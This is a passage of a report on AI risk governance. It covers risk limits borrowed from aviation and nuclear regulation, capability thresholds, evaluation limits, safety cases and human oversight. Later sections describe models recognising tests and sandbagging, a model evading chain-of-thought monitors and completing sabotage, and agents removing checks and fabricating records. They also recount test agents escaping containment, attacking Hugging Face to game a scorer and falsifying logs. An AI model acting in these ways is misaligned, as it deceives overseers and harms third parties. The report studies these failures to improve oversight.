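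Expected loss also treats 10,000 losses of $10 million as equal to one loss of $100 billion. A society can absorb the small losses one at a time and learn from each. If Hazard B is an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off, society may not get the chance to learn from the first occurrence.

The third difficulty is justifying the 0.1% estimate. If experts can say only that the probability lies between 0.001% and 5%, the expected loss is between $1 million and $5 billion a year. Hazard B is the larger risk only if its probability exceeds 0.005%, and nobody can tell 0.005% from 0.001% for an event that has never happened. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to such problems. They mention an alternative from climate and disaster planning called robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many possible futures and look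 for an option that does tolerably in most of them. Its suitability for frontier AI remains largely untested.

### Fixed limits in aviation and nuclear power

Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and finds that government agencies, rather than the firms, commonly define the acceptable level of risk. The firms have to show that they meet it, and inspectors check.

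The strictest well-known limit comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives manufacturers of large aircraft these guideline figures:

| Severity of a failure | Example of the effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
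| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity requires the probability to be a hundred times lower, whereas on the five-by-five matrix a small drop in the likelihood grade can offset a step. "Catastrophic" also starts at two deaths here, far below any definition used for AI.

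The limit of one in a billion per flight-hour dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems, which gave one in 10 million. They then assumed a round number of at most 100 possible catastrophic failures per aircraft and divided the total equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. Across 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, a failure exactly at the limit would have about a 7.5% chance of happening at least once.

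A manufacturer applies the limit to each failure separately. Suppose an aircraft would crash if two pumps failed together, and each pump fails about once in 100,000 flight-hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both happen in the same hour is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if a single cable powers both pumps and breaks once in 10 million hours, the risk is 100 times the limit. The design would also violate the rule that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. The FAA adds that meeting the limit is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

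In the United Kingdom, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two limits on any one person's yearly risk of death from a radiation accident. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), an ONR consultation draft, sets the upper limit at 1 in 10,000 and the lower at 1 in a million. (Ziosi and colleagues quote these figures per plant, but ONR applies them to the individual.) Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable. Inspectors look hard for improvements, and the plant may continue operating only if no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk in the short term and the operator has a plan to reduce it later. Otherwise they consider a shutdown. Between the two limits, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Below the lower limit, inspectors leave the operator alone as long as the risk estimate is credible.

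For accidents that could kill 100 people or more, ONR sets both limits lower, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year for the whole site. It also warns operators not to justify a dangerous period by averaging the risk over a longer one. The law requires operators to do what is reasonably practicable. The limits themselves have no legal force, but they help inspectors decide where to look.

Published estimates for AI are far above these limits. The expert panel in the previous section gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities over five years, or about 4.7% a year. That is almost 5,000 times ONR's upper limit for 100 deaths, which is 0.001% a year. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since the panel gave opinions about all AI worldwide and the limit applies to one site. But even the lowest forecast in that section, a 0.01% chance that AI kills 800 million people by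 2030, comes to more than 0.001% a year.

### Capability thresholds

Developers of frontier models rarely express their limits as probabilities. They mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger a safeguard or a halt.

To set a threshold, a developer starts with a threat scenario, such as a small group with some scientific training that wants to make a biological weapon but keeps failing in the laboratory. The developer then works out which model ability would get the group past this obstacle, perhaps explaining why an experiment went wrong. Next it chooses a test and a result that will count as crossing the threshold, such as novices solving half of a set of harmless stand-in problems with the model's help. Finally, it specifies the safeguards that must be in place before anyone can use a model that gets this result, which might include filters on dangerous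 questions and tighter security against theft of the model. Developers apply the same method to cyberattacks and to the automation of AI research.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats the model's ability as the hazard, the release of a weapon as the event, and mass injury and death as the consequence. A capability threshold is therefore a limit on a hazard, like a rule about how much explosive a warehouse may hold. Such a rule can be sensible even if nobody has worked out the probability of an explosion.

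The main argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test a model now but cannot observe the yearly probability of an attack that has never happened. The thresholds are also arguably closer to normal safety practice than they appear, because established regulators use hazards and design rules when they cannot estimate probabilities. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds, and it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. ONR allows its inspectors to concentrate on the hazard where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain.

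The usual criticism of capability thresholds is that they are used as a proxy for risk but don't measure it. Suppose ten groups a year try to build a weapon, and with a model's help each has a 0.5% chance of success. The chance of at least one successful attack is about 5% a year. If a war or a new extremist movement raises the number of groups to 50, the chance rises to about 22%. The model and its test results haven't changed, so the developer's threshold doesn't reflect the increased risk. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that thresholds often neglect the threat landscape and other outside factors, which makes safeguards hard to calibrate. The developer knows it needs a filter but cannot work out how effective the filter must be.

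Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, criticises the first version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since revised. The policy sorted models into safety levels according to their test results and other evidence. Kasirzadeh compares this to estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending from a criminal record. Nobody can observe the risk directly in either case, so the estimate is only as good as the link between the evidence and the risk. Kasirzadeh also objects that the policy defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage "directly caused" by a model, without rigorously justifying those numbers. A company that wanted to avoid stricter safeguards could argue for higher numbers. Someone could also combine several models that each stay below a threshold to do what none could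 do alone.

Developers also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some withhold the model or stop developing it, while others set a series of thresholds, each requiring stricter safeguards. Under the EU's code, developers should also include a safety margin in case the model's abilities improve after testing, the tests miss some of its abilities, or people get around the safeguards. In the biology example, the developer might act when novices solved 35% of the problems instead of 50%. Companies' own frameworks often have no such margin.

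### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A developer may conclude that its model is dangerous but release it anyway, arguing that people could do the same damage without it. This argument is based on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk at a chosen baseline.

The argument has some force, because if anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects nobody. European transport regulators apply a similar principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk stays the same or falls. New AI models are often used alongside existing ones, so the total risk can rise even if each new model is as safe as the last.

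The choice of baseline makes a large difference. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. The last two baselines change as new models are released.

Suppose the models already available create a 1% yearly chance of a major attack. Two companies each release four models a year, and each promises that a new model will raise the risk at the time of its release by no more than a tenth. If every release adds the full tenth, the yearly chance reaches almost 10% after three years and 24 releases, although both companies kept their promise and no single release looked alarming. Researchers call this the "boiling frog" problem. If the companies had instead frozen the baseline at 1% and agreed never to exceed 2%, one of them would have had to stop at the eighth release, at the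 end of the first year.

A company that kept to a frozen baseline while a careless rival ignored it would lose customers without reducing total risk much. This is a better reason for a regulator to set the baseline for everyone than for each company to keep measuring itself against the others.

### Attempts to calculate the risk

Several groups have tried to estimate AI risk directly. Ziosi and colleagues describe two proposals from 2025 that borrow from the nuclear and aviation industries. Campos and colleagues set out a complete risk management process in which developers trace how each risk could turn into harm. Wisakanto and colleagues trace these paths in both directions, forwards from a model's abilities and backwards from possible disasters, and also look at how a harm could grow as it spreads through society. (Wisakanto is one of Ziosi's co-authors, as is Murray, whose work comes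 next, so this is not an outsider's assessment.)

Murray and colleagues go further towards quantifying risk in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They break a scenario into parts that people can estimate separately, such as how many attackers there are, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. They first estimate these figures for a world without AI assistance, then ask experts how a model of a given ability, as measured by standard tests, would change them. For each figure, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. This procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence.

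A made-up estimate for ransomware attacks on small firms in one country over a year shows how the method works. In these attacks, criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment.

| | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 8% | 4% to 16% |
| Loss per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 | $125,000 to $500,000 |
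| Total loss | $10 million | $40 million | See below |

The best guess is that AI raises the yearly loss from $10 million to $40 million. If all three figures are at the bottom of their ranges, the loss with AI is $5 million, and if all three are at the top, it is $320 million. Such extremes are unlikely when the errors are independent, because a high figure in one row will often go with a low one in another. If the experts are 80% confident in each range, and overestimates and underestimates by the same factor are equally likely, the 80% range for the total is about $12 million to $133 million. It would be wider if the experts shared a mistake, such as overestimating how well the standard tests predict real attacks.

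Barrett and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They used threat intelligence and past cases to estimate the baseline risk without AI, and one specialist reviewed each baseline. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated the effect of AI. The team also generated estimates with language models, and one expert checked these for implausible values. This is a small group of experts for such a large question, and cybercrime is one of the easier risks to estimate because attacks happen every day and leave records.

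An estimate for one scenario also doesn't give the total risk from a model. The British regulators who certified Concorde started from a total acceptable risk and divided it among the possible failures. Developers usually judge each AI risk separately, so nine scenarios that each fall just below a limit could add up to a total that nobody would have accepted. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to add the risks up, or on whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

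Sceptics reply that numbers like these are too unreliable to base a decision on. If the company in the ransomware example had set its limit at $50 million, the best guess would be under the limit, but much of the range would be over it. A single figure of $40 million in a board paper would also look far more reliable than it is. The objection is stronger for loss of control, because there is no historical record for even a baseline.

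But a wide range can settle some decisions. With a limit of $500 million, the company could go ahead, since even the most pessimistic combination falls below it. Unlike a score of 15 out of 25, the estimate also shows which assumptions matter most. A developer can also require in advance that the top of the range, rather than the best guess, be below the limit. Under that rule, the $50 million limit would require more safeguards, and better evidence would be worth paying for because it could narrow the range.

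For catastrophic risks such as a biological attack or a loss of control, the top of any honest range of estimates would probably exceed a limit like ONR's, so this rule would let the developer release almost nothing. A developer or regulator unwilling to accept that would have to keep capability thresholds for these risks and use the estimates for narrower purposes, such as working out how many attacks a filter has to block.

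## What tests can and cannot show

A capability threshold works only if the developer's test can detect the capability. If a model can help with a biological weapon but the test misses this, the developer will place the model below the threshold and omit the safeguards. Auditors who test for bias seldom have this problem, because they want to know how a system usually behaves, which is easier to find out than the most it could do.

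### Typical behaviour and maximum ability

The retailer's audit of its hiring tool gave a selection-rate ratio of 0.6 (18% of women shortlisted against 30% of men). The 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.51 to 0.71, so the tool clearly missed the retailer's minimum of 0.8. After retraining, the ratio was 0.9, with an interval from about 0.78 to 1.03, so the retailer had not quite ruled out a ratio below its minimum. Twice as many applications with the same result would have raised the lower end to about 0.82.

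More data of the same kind can answer the question here, because past applications resemble future ones and the tool processes an auditor's file like any other. NIST's framework suits such tests because it recommends that organisations demonstrate a system's performance in conditions like those in which people will use it.

Testers use a dangerous-capability evaluation to find the most a model can do. If a model succeeds at explaining, for instance, why a laboratory experiment went wrong, they know it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the question badly, withheld a useful tool or given up too soon. An attacker with a month to spare might get the model to succeed. In the earlier privacy test of GPT-4, for example, a tester who stopped after simply asking for the email addresses would have reported a perfect score.

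Kasirzadeh makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The results depend on the testers' expertise and creativity, which may not match those of a malicious user. A framework that covers both kinds of test should therefore record a pass differently for each. For a capability evaluation, the record also needs to show how hard the testers tried, including their hours, their expertise and the tools they gave the model.

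### Three million clean trials

Some dangers depend on how often an agent fails. An agent that can delete files or switch off a security alert may do so wrongly once in a thousand tasks or once in a billion. The developer can run it many times and count the failures, but finding none does not prove that it never fails.

If the agent fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance equal to 5%. For small p, (1 - p)^n is close to e^(-pn), so the bound is about -ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such trials, and a single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

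If each trial takes an hour, three million trials would take 342 years of agent time, or 125 days with 1,000 copies running day and night. A large company could afford that, though perhaps not for every new version of a model. Even then, a result of one failure in a million might not be reassuring, because a model that carries out ten million tasks a day would fail ten times a day.

Aircraft manufacturers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. To show through flight tests alone that an aircraft meets the FAA's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, they would need about three billion hours, or 40 times the lifetime flying of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. They test the parts instead. Each pump in the earlier example would need only about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, and if the pumps fail independently, multiplying their failure rates gives the rate for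 both together. Nobody can yet divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates and combine those rates in this way.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and neither assumption is safe for a capable agent. Every copy of a model has the same flaws. If engineers write 3,000 scenarios and run each one 1,000 times, but the agent nearly always does the same thing in the same scenario, the three million trials are worth little more as evidence than 3,000, and the bound is about one in a thousand. In use, a shared flaw can also make thousands of copies fail at the same time.

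Making tests representative of real use is harder still, because attackers search for the one input that causes a failure, and agents work for longer and with more tools in real use than in the tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. During limited use by OpenAI's own staff, the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and then restored access to a limited group.

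Developers can make tests more representative by drawing them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers simulated a model's deployment before release to predict how often it would misbehave. For 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave a better prediction than the previous model's record did. The method is useful for common faults but less so for rare ones, because some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use, as OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment*.

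### A laboratory trial with novices

Developers often judge the risk of biological weapons from written tests of a model's knowledge. A better but much slower method is to give people the model and see what they can do with it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Between June and August 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus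 and measuring RNA. Together, these resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The instructions gave goals without methods, and participants chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The preregistered main outcome was completion of the core sequence of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

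Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by a quarter or more than doubled it. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main outcome because they chose the analysis after the trial. However, it fits the finding that more of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

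The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The trial does make a very large effect unlikely. A fivefold increase on a typical task, for example, is far outside the interval.

The study also shows that written tests are poor predictors of how much a model helps a novice in practice. Leading models had outscored experts on some biology benchmarks, but in the laboratory they frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices often lacked the knowledge to notice. Both groups in the study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

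The question is still open for later models. Participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 of the trial, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with sequences, and people may have become better at using them. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. A trained biologist would also get more out of the same model, since they could spot a bad answer. But the work was easier than a real project would be, because participants had a working laboratory and did not have to buy materials or join the tasks together. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

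Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. That delay is a problem for any developer who wants to base a release decision on evidence this good.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these methods are less informative if a model behaves differently when it is tested. AI models can increasingly recognise tests, and this sometimes changes what they do. OpenAI researchers compared six models in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), in 57% to 84% of the test cases the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of the real cases.

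All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. This is the opposite of the obvious worry, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. The models' behaviour seems to have depended on what they took the test to be measuring, so a developer cannot correct for recognition by subtracting a fixed amount from a test score. According to OpenAI, models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was somewhat useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong rate. The researchers caution that the match between test cases and real ones was approximate and that six models is a small sample.

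For dangerous-capability evaluations, the greater concern is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that a model might do this on a person's instructions or on its own initiative. Anthropic adds that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe. A developer whose model scores below a threshold therefore needs evidence that the score reflects the model's full ability.

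Developers have looked for such evidence in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A monitor, often another AI model, can search this text for signs of cheating or sabotage. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* points out that OpenAI's own model card calls the loss of monitorability "substantial".

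OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But fewer flags could mean that a model misbehaves less or that its misbehaviour is harder to see. The loss of monitorability makes it harder to tell which, to the extent that the flags rely on the model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

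### Earlier tests and other kinds of evidence

One improvement is to begin testing during training. OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well, and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Its September 2026 guidelines also say developers should track how often a model recognises tests and set "blocking thresholds" for this, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Early tests would have helped the developer in the earlier example, whose engineers used a new model for four months before anyone tested its safety. But tests can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

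Developers can also combine methods that have different weaknesses. OpenAI compares models on fixed sets of test tasks, though the models may recognise the tasks. It also monitors real work, which includes situations nobody thought to test, but a rare failure may take months to appear. Finally, it uses auditing agents, which are AI systems that search for misbehaviour, and gives them enough computing power to try many variations of a task. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost data.

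Combining tests catches more dangerous models only if the tests miss different ones. Suppose a developer uses three tests, each of which misses 10% of dangerous models. If their misses are independent, all three together miss only 0.1%. If all three rely on the model's written reasoning and the model leaves out the incriminating part, they could all miss the same 10%. Evidence from the model's internal workings would help because it does not depend on what the model writes. OpenAI has agreed to let Goodfire, a company that studies these internal workings, analyse training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

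### A short safety case

Test results alone do not show whether a system is safe enough, so several researchers and companies want developers to write safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as a way for developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Those guidelines cover only training, but OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal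 use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use a new model, M, for three months. In its safety case, the developer claims that M, given the permissions it has, will not covertly work against the developer during that time. It argues that any such tendency would have come from training and would have shown up in tests or in a pilot with a few engineers. The four steps below use invented evidence, but they follow the claims that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will assess at OpenAI, as listed in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

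| Step in the argument | Evidence | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Staff reviewed the training tasks and repaired those that M could win by cheating | The reviewers missed some tasks |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Auditing agents made 30,000 attempts and found none | M recognised the tests |
| M has not attempted subversion in internal use | Monitors found no attempt in 300,000 pilot tasks | The monitors missed some attempts |
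| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Monitors caught M in 90% of trials in which testers told it to sabotage a task | M hides its reasoning better in other situations |

The last step is the weakest, because the two before it depend on it. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 clean tasks put the rate of attempts below one in 100,000, but only if the monitors catch every attempt. If they catch one in ten, the bound rises to one in 10,000, and if they catch none, the pilot provides no bound. OpenAI's findings on Astra cast doubt on this last step. The developer would need evidence that does not rely on M's reasoning, or it could make a narrower claim, for example by not allowing M to start training runs.

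The main objection to safety cases is that they can look complete when they are not. The people who write them usually want the project to go ahead, and if nobody thought of a hazard, the document won't show that it is missing. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Engineers also understood that aircraft far better than anyone understands a frontier model. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

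According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, OpenAI's guidelines address bias in an argument by having another team member write a dissent that looks for holes in it. The training team must respond to the dissent. The dissent should catch some wishful thinking, but it is less likely to catch a hazard that nobody in the company has imagined, which is one reason to bring in outside assessors as well.

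A safety case is probably more useful for refusing permission than for granting it. Kasirzadeh argues that until better tests exist, the burden of proof at the higher levels of risk should fall on whoever wants to go ahead. Under that rule, until the developer could support the last row of the table, it would have to keep M from its engineers, even if nobody had ever seen M misbehave.

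## Human oversight, incident response and the authority to stop

The safety case for model M depended on whether anyone would notice M misbehaving. Responsible-AI frameworks also depend on people noticing problems, because they assume that tests will miss some faults and rely on people to watch the system in use and switch it off if necessary. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and spent three days attacking another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The published record shows in unusual detail where human oversight failed.

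### Oversight on paper

NIST's framework treats human oversight mainly as a matter of assigning responsibilities. Under the Govern function, an organisation defines the roles of the people who oversee its AI systems, and under Map it documents how they will do so. Under Manage, it makes someone responsible for overriding or deactivating a system that departs from its intended use. NIST lets the amount of oversight vary, and gives video compression as an example where a model may need none.

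An overseer can approve decisions before they take effect, watch the system and step in, or check the records afterwards. The retailer's hiring tool had all three forms of oversight, through its recruiters, named manager and monthly check. This oversight may still be weaker than it looks, because a recruiter with 300 applications to get through by Friday will probably accept most of the rankings without much thought. NIST acknowledges that how far people are empowered and motivated to challenge an AI system's output "requires further studies".

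### The advice to cease

*Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of NIST's framework, advises stopping when the level of risk is unacceptable. Its examples are significant harm that is imminent, severe harm that is already occurring, and catastrophic risks that are present.

The advice doesn't specify who decides. Under Govern, executives take responsibility for decisions about risk, so the decision is presumably theirs, but they also have the most to lose from a delay. The framework also doesn't specify whether an engineer who sees something alarming on a night shift may stop the system before asking permission.

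NIST also leaves open what evidence would show that a catastrophic risk is "present". Severe harm that is already occurring is easy to recognise, but a catastrophic risk can be present for years without anything happening. Suppose a developer's biologists estimate a 2% chance that a new model could guide a novice to a working weapon. One executive might call this a catastrophic risk and stop work, while another might say that no such risk is present until a test confirms it. Both could claim to be following NIST. Work would continue while they argued, or if they never discussed the matter.

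The advice is also not one of the framework's 72 outcomes. The nearest outcome, under Manage, is a decision about whether development or deployment should proceed, and an organisation can satisfy it by deciding either way, however hastily. NIST partly concedes the problem when it says that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where nobody can settle how much risk to tolerate. An organisation could fill these gaps by naming the person who decides, listing the evidence that counts, and making a halt the default when people disagree.

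### The conditions for effective oversight

Lawyers at Katten, a US law firm, argue in The National Law Review that this approach works only if the people in charge understand the system, tests reveal how it will behave in use, and someone can intervene while it still matters. For a system that is already running, this means the overseer must understand its behaviour and see it in time to act.

The retailer's manager meets these conditions easily because there is only one ratio to watch. They are harder to meet with an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour. Its overseer may not know why it took a particular step, or may learn of the step only after it has taken effect. The agent may also have opened accounts or copied files that remain after it stops.

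### Six weeks of warnings

The Hugging Face incident began with ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in an isolated environment without some of its usual safeguards, to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without the internet. Most ran on a research model that it never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

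According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board in late May and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal software service as a message board and as a route into the network. They advised that the run did not have to stop.

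On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version, but the leaders of the response did not realise how significant the message board was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC.

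They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the staff found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI announced the link the following day.

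Two investigators from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how ExploitGym scored answers, so that they could get credit for tasks they had no legitimate way to solve. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

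The independent investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

### How each condition failed

On 27 June, the staff on call could see some of what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered. This is an easy mistake in a hacking test, where an agent that breaks into things looks like a success. More staff watching the same screens might have misjudged it too.

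The most informative evidence was in the agents' written reasoning, which nobody was monitoring. OpenAI had automated monitors for such reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques with hindsight during the investigation. The agents' reasoning was also unusually frank. Astra would be harder to monitor because, as OpenAI acknowledges, its reasoning reveals less.

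People could not have done the monitors' work by reading. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 130,000 hours, or 65 working years. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although it was one of the two models under investigation. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified the record of some of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small trials of this.

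On 19 July, the response was too slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained control of more of its systems.

### The incident under NIST's four functions

OpenAI had no duty to follow NIST's framework, but the framework can still be tested against the incident. The table lists the most relevant recommendations.

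| Function | NIST's recommendation | What happened | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Clear lines of communication about risk | A team saw the message board in May, but leaders did not appreciate its significance in July | Poor execution |
| Govern | An inventory of AI systems | OpenAI reported the research model's family shut down by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July | Poor execution |
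| Map | A documented process for human oversight | Staff on call advised on 27 June that the run could continue | Too general: no rule for when to stop |
| Measure | Monitoring of systems in production | Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning during the tests | Missing: a test is not production |
| Manage | Someone responsible for deactivating a system that departs from its intended use | Responders stopped the runs on 19 July, but not on 27 June | Too general: no duty to use the power |
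| Manage | A procedure for responding to unknown risks | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing within two days | Too general: no condition for a restart |
| Manage | Communication about incidents to the people affected | OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the link | Missing: no deadline |

Only the first two rows clearly show failures to do what the framework recommends. OpenAI's documents are ambiguous about the rest. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post the same day it wrote "should have", which implies that it had a duty to respond earlier. Under NIST's text, the decision of 27 June was only a missed opportunity, because staff who consider a problem and decide to continue have followed the process.

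The framework might even have made the tests seem less urgent. NIST suggests that systems designed to interact only with other computers, and trained on data that isn't sensitive, may deserve lower priority at first. Agents in a sealed test environment seem to fit the first part of that description. But NIST also says that such systems can have wider effects and that organisations should reassess them regularly.

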